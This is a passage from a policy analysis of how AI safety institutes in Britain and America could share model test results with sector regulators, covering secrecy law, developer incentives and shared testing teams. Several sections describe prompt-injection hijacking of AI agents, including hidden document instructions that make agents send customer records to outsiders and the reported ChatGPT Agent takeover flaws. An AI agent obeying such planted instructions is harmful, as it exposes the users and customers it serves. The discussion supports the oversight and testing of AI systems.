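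The institutes' methods could answer some of these questions even where their present tests don't. In a study by the British institute, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. The medical trial made a similar comparison and found that the models gave people no advantage, so a regulator can't predict from one task how much a model will help with another. But the institute could run the same kind of comparison on the triage tool, with nurses reviewing its results, if the regulator supplied the cases and the company provided access.

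## What prevents institutes from sharing test results with regulators

Even when a test of a frontier model would answer a regulator's question, the regulator may never see the result. Suppose an institute tests a developer's new model two months before release. The testers build agents on the model, hide instructions in documents the agents read, and find that in 50 of 100 attempts the agents obey the instructions and send customers' records to an outsider. A bank plans to use the model in an agent that reads complaints. The bank's supervisor would want to know about the weakness before the agent is put into use.

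The institute will share its test results with the developer, which is usually the purpose of such tests. It may have to overcome five barriers before it can send the same report to the regulator.

| Barrier | What it can prevent | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Use of the result for any purpose the developer didn't agree to | The developer |
| Trade secrecy and confidentiality law | Disclosure of how the model or its safeguards work | The developer, or a law that authorises disclosure |
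| Security classification | Access by anyone without clearance | The agency that classified the result |
| Lack of an information gateway | Sharing against the developer's wishes | Parliament or Congress |
| The supervisor's own disclosure duties | Secrecy once the supervisor relies on the result | Parliament or Congress, within limits set by the courts |

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a real case with a similar failure rate. In July 2025 the American centre found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The testers combined them with a hijacking attack and could then take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. The centre told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day and published an account in September.

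A supervisor who heard about those flaws a week later could not have acted usefully on the information. But some flaws take months to fix, and a developer may release the model in the meantime. In those cases it matters a good deal whether the institute can tell anyone else.

### What is public about the access agreements

| Developer | Agreement with the American centre | Agreement with the UK | Published text |
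|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | July 2025 | British memorandum |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | February 2025 | British memorandum |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | December 2025 | British memorandum |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2026 | None known |
| xAI | May 2026 | None known | None known |

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the institute's first two agreements with developers as memoranda of understanding. A spokesperson refused to release them because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The public did learn that the institute would have access to major models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements to the developers.

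NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the three agreements of May 2026 and described the tests. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators from across government may take part, so in principle a bank supervisor's specialist could join them. However, these evaluators give their feedback through the national-security taskforce, TRAINS, which has no known members from financial regulators.

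Britain has published more. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's host, signed its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). In July, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to frontier models and runs for 36 months. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents are not legally binding and contain no term on passing results to regulators.

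Both documents also allow for separate binding agreements. A contract with confidentiality terms would matter far more to the bank's supervisor than the memorandum does, but no such contract is public. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions a further research memorandum covering shared data and joint publications. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* lists subjects for joint work with both institutes but gives no confidentiality terms. Outsiders therefore don't know who controls a result, who may read it, or how long a developer can review a report before the institute publishes it.

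The British institute shares its findings with others. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts as the groups the institute deals with day to day. In May 2026 the institute also agreed to share information on emerging capabilities and risks with its Australian counterpart, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian institute therefore has a clearer published route to British findings than a UK bank supervisor has.

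An institute sometimes has no results to share because it has not tested the model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers did. British regulators could then have to wait for a decision in Washington before their own institute had results to share.

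### American secrecy law

Staff at the American centre would first have to consider the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalty is dismissal plus a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Sharing the figure of 50 in 100 would disclose little about how the developer built its model. The full report would be riskier to share, because it might describe safeguards that the developer has shown to nobody else.

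The Trade Secrets Act has no explicit exception for sharing with another federal agency. Officials can argue that sharing for a public purpose is lawful, but an employee who could go to prison if that argument failed has good reason to wait for the developer's written consent. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure if Congress granted the power to make it. An agency's general power to manage its own records is not enough. A memorandum between NIST and a bank supervisor would therefore give staff little protection unless a statute authorised the sharing or the developer consented to it.

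Another worry is that a journalist could use the Freedom of Information Act to get the copy sent to the supervisor. (Federal agencies can't use the Act to get documents from each other, but a state insurance regulator can file a request.) Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

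The exemption covers information "obtained from a person", but the centre itself produces the hijacking rate by testing a model that the developer supplies. Courts have generally treated government-generated information as outside the exemption, unless releasing it would reveal what the company supplied. A developer therefore can't be sure that an embarrassing score would stay private.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, can limit what an agency discloses. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the agency must not disclose confidential commercial information obtained from its partner. It may also protect results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) gives the same five-year limit.

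It isn't clear that the large developers have this protection. NIST described the 2024 documents as memoranda and the 2026 ones simply as agreements. The centre has a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working on confidential data but doesn't develop frontier models. If the newer agreements with developers are CRADAs, their test results are safer from public records requests, but a supervisor still has no right to see them.

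Classification is harder to overcome. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. Officials are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", a phrase that doesn't mention regulators. The Treasury helps lead the work and houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, but the order gives that office no right to read the assessments.

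American officials can read classified information only if they have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Suppose the government classified the hijacking result and the bank's supervisor had one employee who met all three conditions. That employee could learn that the model was unsafe for reading complaints but couldn't put the reason in a letter to the bank.

The order also set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply to this access. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials from several parts of the administration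 would review each model in high-security environments that log everyone who has access. The threshold for which models the order covers is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A supervisor may therefore not know which models the government has tested or which results to ask for.

### British confidentiality law and the financial regulators

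British law gives the UK institute more freedom but less certainty. A government department can generally share information unless a law or duty protects it. If the developer doesn't object, the institute can send the hijacking result to the FCA immediately.

If the developer objects to sharing test results, the institute has to consider the duty of confidence. English courts protect information that is confidential in nature and was received in circumstances implying a duty to keep it confidential. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it can apply even though the published memoranda are non-binding. A court can excuse a disclosure made in the public interest, and a serious danger to bank customers might qualify. But staff would have to guess what a judge would decide, and if they guessed wrong, the institute could lose access to the developer's next model. An information gateway would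 remove the guesswork by specifying who may receive which information and for what purposes.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the government several grounds for refusing public requests.

| Section | What it protects | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about security bodies, including GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Information whose exemption national security requires | Yes |
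| 36 | The effective conduct of public affairs | Yes, for government departments |
| 41 | Information received from others, if disclosure would be an actionable breach of confidence | No, though the law of confidence has its own |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41 has the same gap as the American exemption, because it covers only information received from someone else and the institute produces its own test scores. Section 43 has no such limit, so the government would probably rely on it to withhold a damaging score. In December 2025, the information rights regulator accepted that DSIT could use sections 36 and 43 to withhold information about ministers' meetings with Amazon (ICO, 2025). The case didn't involve AI tests, but it shows that these exemptions can protect a government's dealings with a technology company.

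Once the FCA has the result, a stricter law applies. Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority from disclosing confidential information about anyone's business that they received for their work, unless both the supplier and the person it concerns consent or Treasury regulations permit it. The same restriction binds anyone who receives the information from them, and a breach can lead to two years in prison. The public can't obtain the information through a freedom of information request either, because the law exempts anything that another statute prohibits an authority from disclosing. A developer therefore has less reason to fear leaks from the FCA than from a regulator without such a statute.

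The same section limits what the FCA can tell the institute. Suppose that after launch, the bank's agent sends 300 customers' records to a criminal, and the institute would learn a great deal from the logs. The regulations let the FCA pass on confidential information to help it carry out its own functions, so it could send the logs and ask why the agent had failed. The FCA would find it much harder to justify sending them only because the institute was studying agents. It may publish or share a summary if nobody can identify a particular firm from it, but even a vague summary could identify the bank if no other bank in the country has had such a leak.

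Similarly, the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act generally forbids FDA staff to reveal a manufacturer's trade secrets to anyone outside the health department, including NIST.

The final barrier is that a supervisor that acts on a test result may have to disclose it. If the FCA decided to fine the bank for launching the agent despite the known weakness, section 394 of the 2000 Act would generally entitle the bank to see the evidence behind the decision, along with material that might undermine it. The FCA can withhold some material after weighing its importance to the bank's case against the harm disclosure would do to another company's commercial interests. American agencies have a similar problem because they usually have to defend their decisions in court on the record they compiled.

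The supervisor can reduce this risk by treating the institute's result as a lead and ordering the bank to test its own agent. If the agent fails, the bank's test becomes the evidence, and the supervisor needs a test of the actual product anyway. The institute's report may still be relevant to the bank's defence, so the supervisor can't promise the developer that nobody will ever ask for it.

### Would developers stop taking part?

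A government could remove all five barriers and still end up with less information. If developers expect test results to reach enforcers, they may stop offering their models. A developer takes part if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit of taking part, p is the chance that a result reaches an enforcer, and L is the loss if it does. The benefit includes free testing by experts and goodwill in government. Suppose B is 2 and L is 20, in millions of pounds. At p = 0.05 the expected loss is 1, so the developer stays. At p = 0.2 it is 4, and the developer leaves. The break-even point is p = 0.1.

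These figures are invented, and no known study has estimated them for a real developer. The argument doesn't depend on exact values, because if L is much larger than B, even a small chance of disclosure is enough to end a voluntary arrangement.

The argument assumes that the developer is free to leave. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and Australia plans compulsory evaluation. A legal duty to open a model makes the inequality irrelevant to basic access, but it may not secure the cooperation that the best tests need. A reluctant company could obey the law without offering the kind of help that OpenAI gave British testers. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. Its engineers also met the testers about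 once a week and built special configurations for them.

Leaving may also damage a developer's reputation. If R is the size of that damage, the developer stays as long as B + R is greater than p × L. With R = 3, the developer in the example would stay even at p = 0.2, because B + R is 5 and p × L is 4. Events in autumn 2026 suggest that R can be large when the request comes from the White House. Six companies signed an accord on AI safety there on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Anthropic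 signed the accord in the same month that it was reported to have refused the British institute, so R may be much smaller when the request comes from a government with less influence over the company.

Developers also differ in how good they expect their results to be. The chance p is the chance of a bad result multiplied by the chance that the institute passes it on. If the institute passed on every bad result, a careful developer with a 5 per cent chance of failing would stay, but a careless one with a 20 per cent chance would leave. The institute would then lose the models that most need testing. A supervisor could respond by asking every bank why it had chosen an untested model, which would put the careless developer at a disadvantage if it refused testing.

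Some bad results would reach an enforcer anyway, through outside researchers or after a theft of customers' data. If the chance of a bad result reaching an enforcer is 0.12 without the institute and 0.2 with it, taking part adds only 0.08 × 20, or 1.6, to the developer's expected loss, so the developer should still keep taking part. Testing can also reduce the loss, because a developer that learns of a flaw before release can fix it before anyone gets hurt.

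The weakest premise is that L, the developer's loss from disclosure, is always large. The bank's supervisor has power over the bank but usually can't fine the developer, so the developer's loss might be a delayed contract. The loss is smaller still once the developer has fixed the flaw. OpenAI chose to publish the ChatGPT Agent flaws after fixing them, which it probably wouldn't have done if it expected serious harm from the disclosure.

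Developers' actions support both sides. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), the president postponed and narrowed the June order, reportedly after several technology executives objected. This suggests that developers resist wider obligations to government. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements under which evaluators from many agencies may take part. Secrecy can also discourage participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described a concern that companies the government hadn't briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

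The participation argument is therefore a convincing reason not to send raw results on unfixed flaws to a body that can punish the developer, but a much weaker reason not to send a delayed warning to the regulator that supervises the developer's customers.

### Ways to share more

| Remedy | What the bank's supervisor learns | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | That agents of this kind can be hijacked, perhaps without the model's name | Bad publicity if readers can identify the model |
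| Severity alert | Which products to check, and how urgently | Delayed or lost sales |
| Cleared staff | The full result, with limits on its use | A leak, or quiet pressure on its customers |
| Shared methods | How to run the test, but nothing about this model | Little, until someone tests a product built on the model |
| Legal gateway | The full result, for purposes set by law | Enforcement, unless the law rules it out |

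A public summary is the easiest way to share test results, but it often arrives too late. The British institute publishes only a selection of its results, and a summary covering many models may leave out the one a bank is using.

A severity alert is more useful because the supervisor learns what to do without the institute explaining the attack. In the example, the institute could use two sentences to warn that agents built on this model can be hijacked through documents and advise banks to keep them away from customer records until the next version. The alert has to name the model, so the developer will still face some embarrassment. The institute could first give the developer 30 days to fix the flaw, or less if banks were already using the model. Executive Order 14409 created a similar Treasury-led clearinghouse for ordinary software flaws, which confirms vulnerabilities and coordinates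 the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse could handle hijacking flaws the same way if its members agreed.

Staff with security clearance can help a supervisor plan. Someone who has read the classified assessments can make an AI attack in a resilience test more realistic without revealing a source. Cleared staff are much less help with the complaints agent, because the supervisor would have to give the bank an order without explaining why.

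Sharing test methods instead of results avoids most of the legal difficulty. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the institute and Anthropic agreed to exchange evaluation methods, and an institute could make the same offer to a regulator. The supervisor would take the hijacking test and require the bank to run it on the complaints agent. The result would describe the bank's own system, so the institute would disclose nothing about the developer's model. However, the test requires time and skill, and the supervisor may not think of running it. Sending an alert with the method would solve the second problem.

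The OpenMined agreement could lead to a technical version of this remedy. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes research on how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. If the research succeeds, an institute could test a bank's agent without seeing the bank's customer data or revealing the test questions. The work is still at the research stage, and no regulator is known to have used it.

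A legal gateway would let institutes share the most information, but it would also need the most careful drafting. The law would have to name the recipients and purposes, restrict onward disclosure, and specify whether a regulator may use a result to punish anyone. American aviation has a precedent for limiting punishment. Pilots and others send confidential safety reports to NASA, which isn't an aviation regulator and which removes their names. A Federal Aviation Administration rule bars the agency from using those reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. This protection encourages people to report their own mistakes.

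Like NASA, an institute is separate from the enforcer. But anonymity would protect developers less well than it protects pilots, because there are thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Regulators could often guess whose model a result concerned, so a gateway for AI would have to rely on limits on how they use the result. In the case of the complaints agent, for example, the law could let the supervisor delay the launch but not fine the developer.

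### Why institutes keep test questions secret

Institutes would still have another reason for secrecy even if every developer agreed to share every result. The UK AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Models can also memorise published questions, which inflates their scores.

Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model can answer 60 per cent of them without having seen them before, so it should score 300. If 200 of the questions and their answers have leaked into its training data, it gets all 200 right and 60 per cent of the other 300, for a total of 380. Its score rises from 60 to 76 per cent although its ability hasn't changed. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect so much text from the web that it is hard to keep a published test out.

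Some test material is also dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus may need a scoring guide with correct laboratory steps, which a criminal could follow. The documents in the hijacking test are less dangerous, but an attacker could still copy the ones that worked.

When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they measure what the institute says they measure. The institute can publish a few sample questions and its scoring rules, and let outside experts inspect the rest under supervision. Regulators have a harder problem, because a bank that contests a finding may be entitled to see the questions its agent failed. The regulator then has to assume that those questions are no longer secret, so it needs a reserve. For example, a supervisor with 600 hijacking documents could use 200 in each case and retire them afterwards, which would cover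 three disputes before its staff had to write more.

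## Whether safety institutes are the right place to pool expertise

A supervisor that has to keep writing new test questions needs testers all year round. It can employ its own or share them with other regulators. The idea of sharing testers predates the safety institutes. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied whether the country's regulators needed to pool their AI capacity. The government commissioned the study, and a working group of regulators advised the researchers throughout.

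The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* draws on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields. The regulators faced similar obstacles, including gaps in knowledge, weak coordination, tight budgets, and trouble attracting and keeping specialists. They valued their existing joint forums, but these covered only some regulators and lacked secure funding. The researchers proposed a voluntary hub, hosted by a politically independent centre of AI expertise, that would train staff, build shared tools, look for gaps in regulation, and help regulators share people and equipment.

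The Turing Institute itself fits that description, so the choice of host calls for some caution. The interviews are good evidence that regulators were short of skills, but they can't show that a hub would have solved the problem. The government is not known to have created one, and the safety institute it founded in 2023 had a different purpose.

### Four premises

The argument for using a safety institute as the hub has four premises: regulators need similar skills, those skills are scarce, one team costs less than many, and the institute already has the team.

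Regulators in different sectors need some of the same skills to test AI systems, but not all. An engineer who can connect test software to a bank's chatbot, repeat each case and check the automated grader can do the same for a clinic's triage tool. But knowing when credit advice is unsuitable doesn't help anyone recognise a dangerous delay in treating an asthma attack. Regulators can therefore pool engineering skills much more easily than knowledge of their sectors.

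The best reason to pool AI expertise is that it is scarce. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, warns that when only a few companies understand a technology, they can steer the rules in their own favour. A single employer with a strong reputation may also recruit better than ten small ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. Someone who would turn down a job as the only AI tester at a small regulator might accept one alongside a hundred colleagues with early access to new models.

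The AI Security Institute has the team, which it described as one of the largest of its kind in the world, but its testers already have full-time work. Moving 15 of its hundred or so specialists to regulators' questions would take about one in seven away from their present work. It could instead hire 15 more, and regulators would benefit from its equipment and reputation, but someone would still have to find and pay the new staff.

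### What a shared team would save

Whether one shared team costs less than separate teams depends on how the regulators use it. In an invented example, ten regulators could either employ five testers each or share a team of 15, with one liaison officer at each regulator to frame its questions and explain the answers.

| Design | Testers | Liaison officers | Sector specialists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
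| Separate teams | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Shared team | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Shared team, with four specialists at each regulator | 15 | 10 | 40 | 65 |

The shared design halves the staff in one case and increases it by 30 per cent in the other. If S is the size of the shared team, N the number of regulators, k the number of specialists each one needs and t the number of testers each would otherwise employ, sharing takes fewer people when

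S + N(1 + k) < N × t

With S = 15, N = 10 and t = 5, sharing takes fewer people as long as k is below 2.5. If each regulator has two specialists, the shared design needs 45 people, compared with 50 for the separate design. If each has four, every regulator has five staff of its own, as many as under the separate design, so the shared team adds to the headcount however many regulators join.

This comparison depends on whether the separate teams would also need the specialists. A tester who spends years inside a medicines regulator learns a good deal about medicines and might not need a specialist's help. If the separate teams do need specialists, that design requires 40 more people, for a total of 90, and the shared design is again the smaller one at 65.

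The amount of testing regulators need matters just as much. If one product test takes a tester three months, 50 testers can complete 200 tests a year and 15 can complete 60. The shared team saves money and still does every test needed only if the regulators need no more than 60 tests a year between them, or six each. A regulator that needs 20 tests a year would keep its own five testers fully occupied.

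Even when the annual total is low, requests can arrive together and exceed the shared team's capacity. If three regulators each need five testers in the same month, the other seven have to wait. Sharing a team works best when all ten regulators are worried about the same new model, because one test can address all their concerns. It works worst when each regulator needs a different product tested by a different deadline.

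A count of staff also leaves out differences in what employees cost. If a tester costs £100,000 a year and a liaison officer or sector specialist costs £60,000, the 50 separate testers cost £5 million and the 65 people in the shared design cost £4.5 million. The shared design is therefore cheaper despite its larger workforce, and it needs only 15 people from the small pool of AI testers. A government that has trouble hiring testers might choose the shared design even if it cost more.

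The example also assumes that one liaison officer can turn a legal duty into a question an engineer can test. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Lawfare that companies and academics would love regulators to say which evaluations they need. A regulator without enough expertise to answer them would also struggle to instruct a shared team.

### Should the institutes widen their mission?

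In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for testing AI in context, together with sector regulators, for effectiveness as well as safety. It based this call on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation or on safety in fields such as medicines.

A drug company can help design a trial, but the medicines regulator decides what evidence is enough and can refuse approval. Drawing on this comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the new legal powers to cover training data and documents as well as models, and to let the safety institute and sector regulators block unsafe releases. It noted that established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry might pay through fees or levies.

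A safety institute can pool expertise without the power to block frontier models. Fifteen testers could help a medicines regulator without that power, and having it would give developers more reason to withhold voluntary cooperation. By 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was calling for a dedicated AI regulator to hold the main powers. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute praised the safety institute's technical capacity but described it as disconnected from regulatory action. A separate regulator would let the safety institute concentrate on testing, although sector regulators would still need someone to test the products they oversee.

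The case against a wider mission is that it could weaken the institute's work on severe risks. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about their concerns (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) reported the letter under a warning that a new advance had accelerated AI and that the people behind it risked losing control. With such concerns to address, the institute's managers would find it hard to assign their best engineers to work on a bank's chatbot.

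Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more for Britain's private testing industry but warn it not to overstretch its technical staff. They would leave funding research and introducing AI into public services to other bodies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise attributed the institute's success to its access to talent and developers' voluntary cooperation, and wanted both protected.

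When the UK AI Safety Institute changed its name in 2025, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, remarked that the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks. On that view, helping sector regulators would be new work. But in 2024 the institute defined advanced AI to include highly capable narrow models that could cause harm in specific domains. A specialised medical model could fit that definition, so the original plan allowed for some work on regulators' questions.

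The objection is convincing if the institute has to reassign existing staff, because a dozen good product tests wouldn't make up for missing a dangerous ability in a model. It is much weaker if the institute gets a separate team with its own budget. Fifteen testers at £100,000 each would cost £1.5 million a year, a little over 2 per cent of the institute's £66 million. Recruitment would be a bigger obstacle than money, and so would the temptation to borrow the new team whenever a developer releases a powerful model.

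### Independence from ministers and developers

The Turing researchers wanted a politically independent host, but the British institute is now part of the Prime Minister's organisation. Suppose ministers have just announced a large investment by an AI company, and the shared team finds that the company's health chatbot misses emergencies. A manager could give the follow-up test a low priority without ordering the team to change its result, and the medicines regulator might never know why the test was late.

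The directors' letter shows that the institute's leaders can bring unwelcome news to a prime minister. But warning about losing control of AI is part of their job, so the letter doesn't show how they would handle a result that embarrassed a favoured company. A better safeguard is for the regulator to choose the question, keep the raw results and have a right to publish them. It could then notice a delay and ask someone else to repeat the test. Even so, a regulator whose independence the law protects has good reason not to depend on the Prime Minister's staff for evidence it will use against a company.

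Developers have a different kind of influence, because the institute needs their goodwill to see unreleased models. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four main developers had not given the British institute the early access it requested. Many of the evaluators the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed thought that current methods suited companies better than regulators or the public. Foreign governments can also interfere with access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold back new models from British testers, and that access returned only after 17 days.

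One reply is that the institute still publishes results developers would rather not see, such as its finding that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. Another is that work for a sector regulator depends less on developers' goodwill. If the regulator can legally require a bank to hand over a test copy of its chatbot, the institute can test it without the model developer's agreement. The concern is therefore much more serious for unreleased models than for finished products. Regulators without any testers aren't independent either, because they have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

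### What regulators have built for themselves

Two British regulators run their own schemes for testing finished products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock for medical devices, and the FCA runs AI Live Testing for financial firms.

| | AI Airlock, phase 2 | AI Live Testing, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 products, from 51 applications | 8 firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS |
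| Products | Clinical notes, discharge summaries, cancer detection and others | Investment support, credit scores, payments by AI agents and others |
| Method | Expert workshops for all; further tests for three products | Controlled tests in live markets with real customers |
| Technical help | Expert committee and academic centres | Advai, a private testing company |
| Findings | Published in June 2026 | Due in the first quarter of 2027 |
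| Known role for the AI Security Institute | None | None |

#### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock began with a pilot in April 2024 that produced four case studies. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the next seven. In workshops, doctors, patients' representatives, companies and other regulators discussed realistic scenarios for each product. Three of the companies also tested their products, first on controlled data and then in the setting where staff would use them, but separately from patients' care. The MHRA calls the second stage real-world testing, although it used past or synthetic data and was not a clinical trial.

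The most instructive results come from TORTUS, a tool that turns speech from consultations into clinical notes. Its maker, Tortus AI, tested two protections. The first, which removes invented content, worked well both in the controlled test and in real conditions. The second, which guards against users who try to manipulate the tool, greatly reduced unwanted behaviour in the controlled test but made no significant difference in real conditions, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it.

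TORTUS also produced content outside its intended purpose, such as material that might influence a diagnosis. Without active guardrails, about 39 per cent of real notes showed signs of such content. With guardrails, the share fell to 20 per cent. A disclaimer didn't prevent the problem. The extra content matters legally because software that helps to diagnose a patient needs more evidence than software that only records a consultation.

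These results support the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument about testing in context, but they also show that a safety institute can't solve the problem only by testing products in its own laboratory. Tortus AI had already tested the finished tool, and one of the results still didn't carry over. Testers need access to workplaces, which the MHRA and the health service are better placed to arrange than an institute whose contacts are mostly AI developers.

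The programme also produced questions that require medical knowledge. Octopath, which examines tissue images for cancer, detected 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested many of the extra detections were real. An engineer who treated the pathologists' count as the right answer would have marked those detections as errors. DeepX Health, whose tool assesses skin lesions, used a workshop to explore how a company could monitor performance on different skin tones, a question of bias that the safety institute has set aside.

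Woodnewton, a research agency that evaluated the programme for the MHRA, found that participants were satisfied with the method but wanted clearer guidance from it. Technical experts thought testing should last six to twelve months, longer than the programme had allowed. Participants also asked for more technical AI expertise within the programme, and staff seconded from the institute could help provide it. The department that then hosted the institute had a seat on the Airlock's governance board, so the two bodies already had a point of contact.

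The institute could also share what it knows about underlying models. One Airlock participant, a health service tool that summarises patients' records at discharge, had a plan for approving updates in advance. Under the plan, a switch to a new foundation model counted as a minor or major change depending partly on whether the new model belonged to the same family and reasoned the same way. An institute that had tested both models could advise on that, and its advice would be useful for every product making the same switch.

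Health Business' *MHRA secures funding to expand AI testing programme* puts the Airlock's budget at £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, less than 2 per cent of the institute's. The Airlock accepted only about one applicant in seven. Its seven products can inform guidance for the whole sector, but a programme of this size can't check every product that companies want to sell.

#### AI Live Testing

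The FCA's scheme starts later in a product's life. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* invites applications from firms with mature prototypes that they intend to launch soon. The first group joined in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing*. The second group began testing in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year. Retail Banker International reports that the trials involve real customers in a controlled live market.

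This is closer to actual use than the Airlock's tests, and it does not rely on invented messages as the credit example does. But real customers can lose money if an AI agent makes the wrong payment, so the firm needs limits on what the agent can do and a way to stop it quickly.

The FCA got technical help from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated AI testing, so it didn't have to wait for a government institute or recruit a full team. Nobody outside the scheme can judge how often the products failed or whether the tests changed any firm's plans until the evaluation appears in 2027. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA* reported that the FCA also planned to publish examples of good and poor practice in 2026.

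The firms in both schemes are volunteers, as in Singapore's pilot. A regulator investigating a reluctant firm would need legal powers and perhaps tougher testers. Still, both schemes show that regulators can organise product tests without a safety institute.

### Private testers or a separate shared unit

Private testers suit intermittent work because a regulator pays only for the tests it orders. The main risk is a conflict of interest, since a company that tests a bank's chatbot for the FCA may hope to sell the same service to the bank. When the contract ends, the regulator also loses much of what the contractor's staff learned.

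Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could improve this market without doing all the testing itself. It would maintain Inspect as a common tool and help set the standards that testers of critical systems must meet, and the national accreditation service would certify companies that met them. A regulator could then choose from a list of qualified testers. Ministers would still need to widen the institute's mandate, but setting standards takes far fewer people than testing every product.

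A separate shared unit would serve only regulators, as PEReN already does for French authorities. Britain tried a limited version in April 2024, when the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office, Ofcom and the competition authority opened a joint advice service for companies whose AI products raised questions for more than one of them. Jones (2025), chief executive of the regulators' forum, the DRCF, wrote in *Regulation isn’t a roadblock* that the service helped 20 young businesses during its one-year pilot. The DRCF also found that the work strengthened relations between its members. But the service gave informal advice to companies and didn't test products for regulators, so it is better evidence that regulators can work together than that they can run a laboratory.

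A new unit would have to recruit its own testers, without the institute's reputation or early access to models. But regulators' requests would not have to wait behind tests of new frontier models. The unit needn't be expensive. The £10 million that ministers offered regulators in 2024 would pay a 15-person team for more than six years, although computing and offices would add to the cost.

### When each arrangement is the better choice

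The choice depends mainly on how many tests a regulator needs and how much of the work is particular to its sector.

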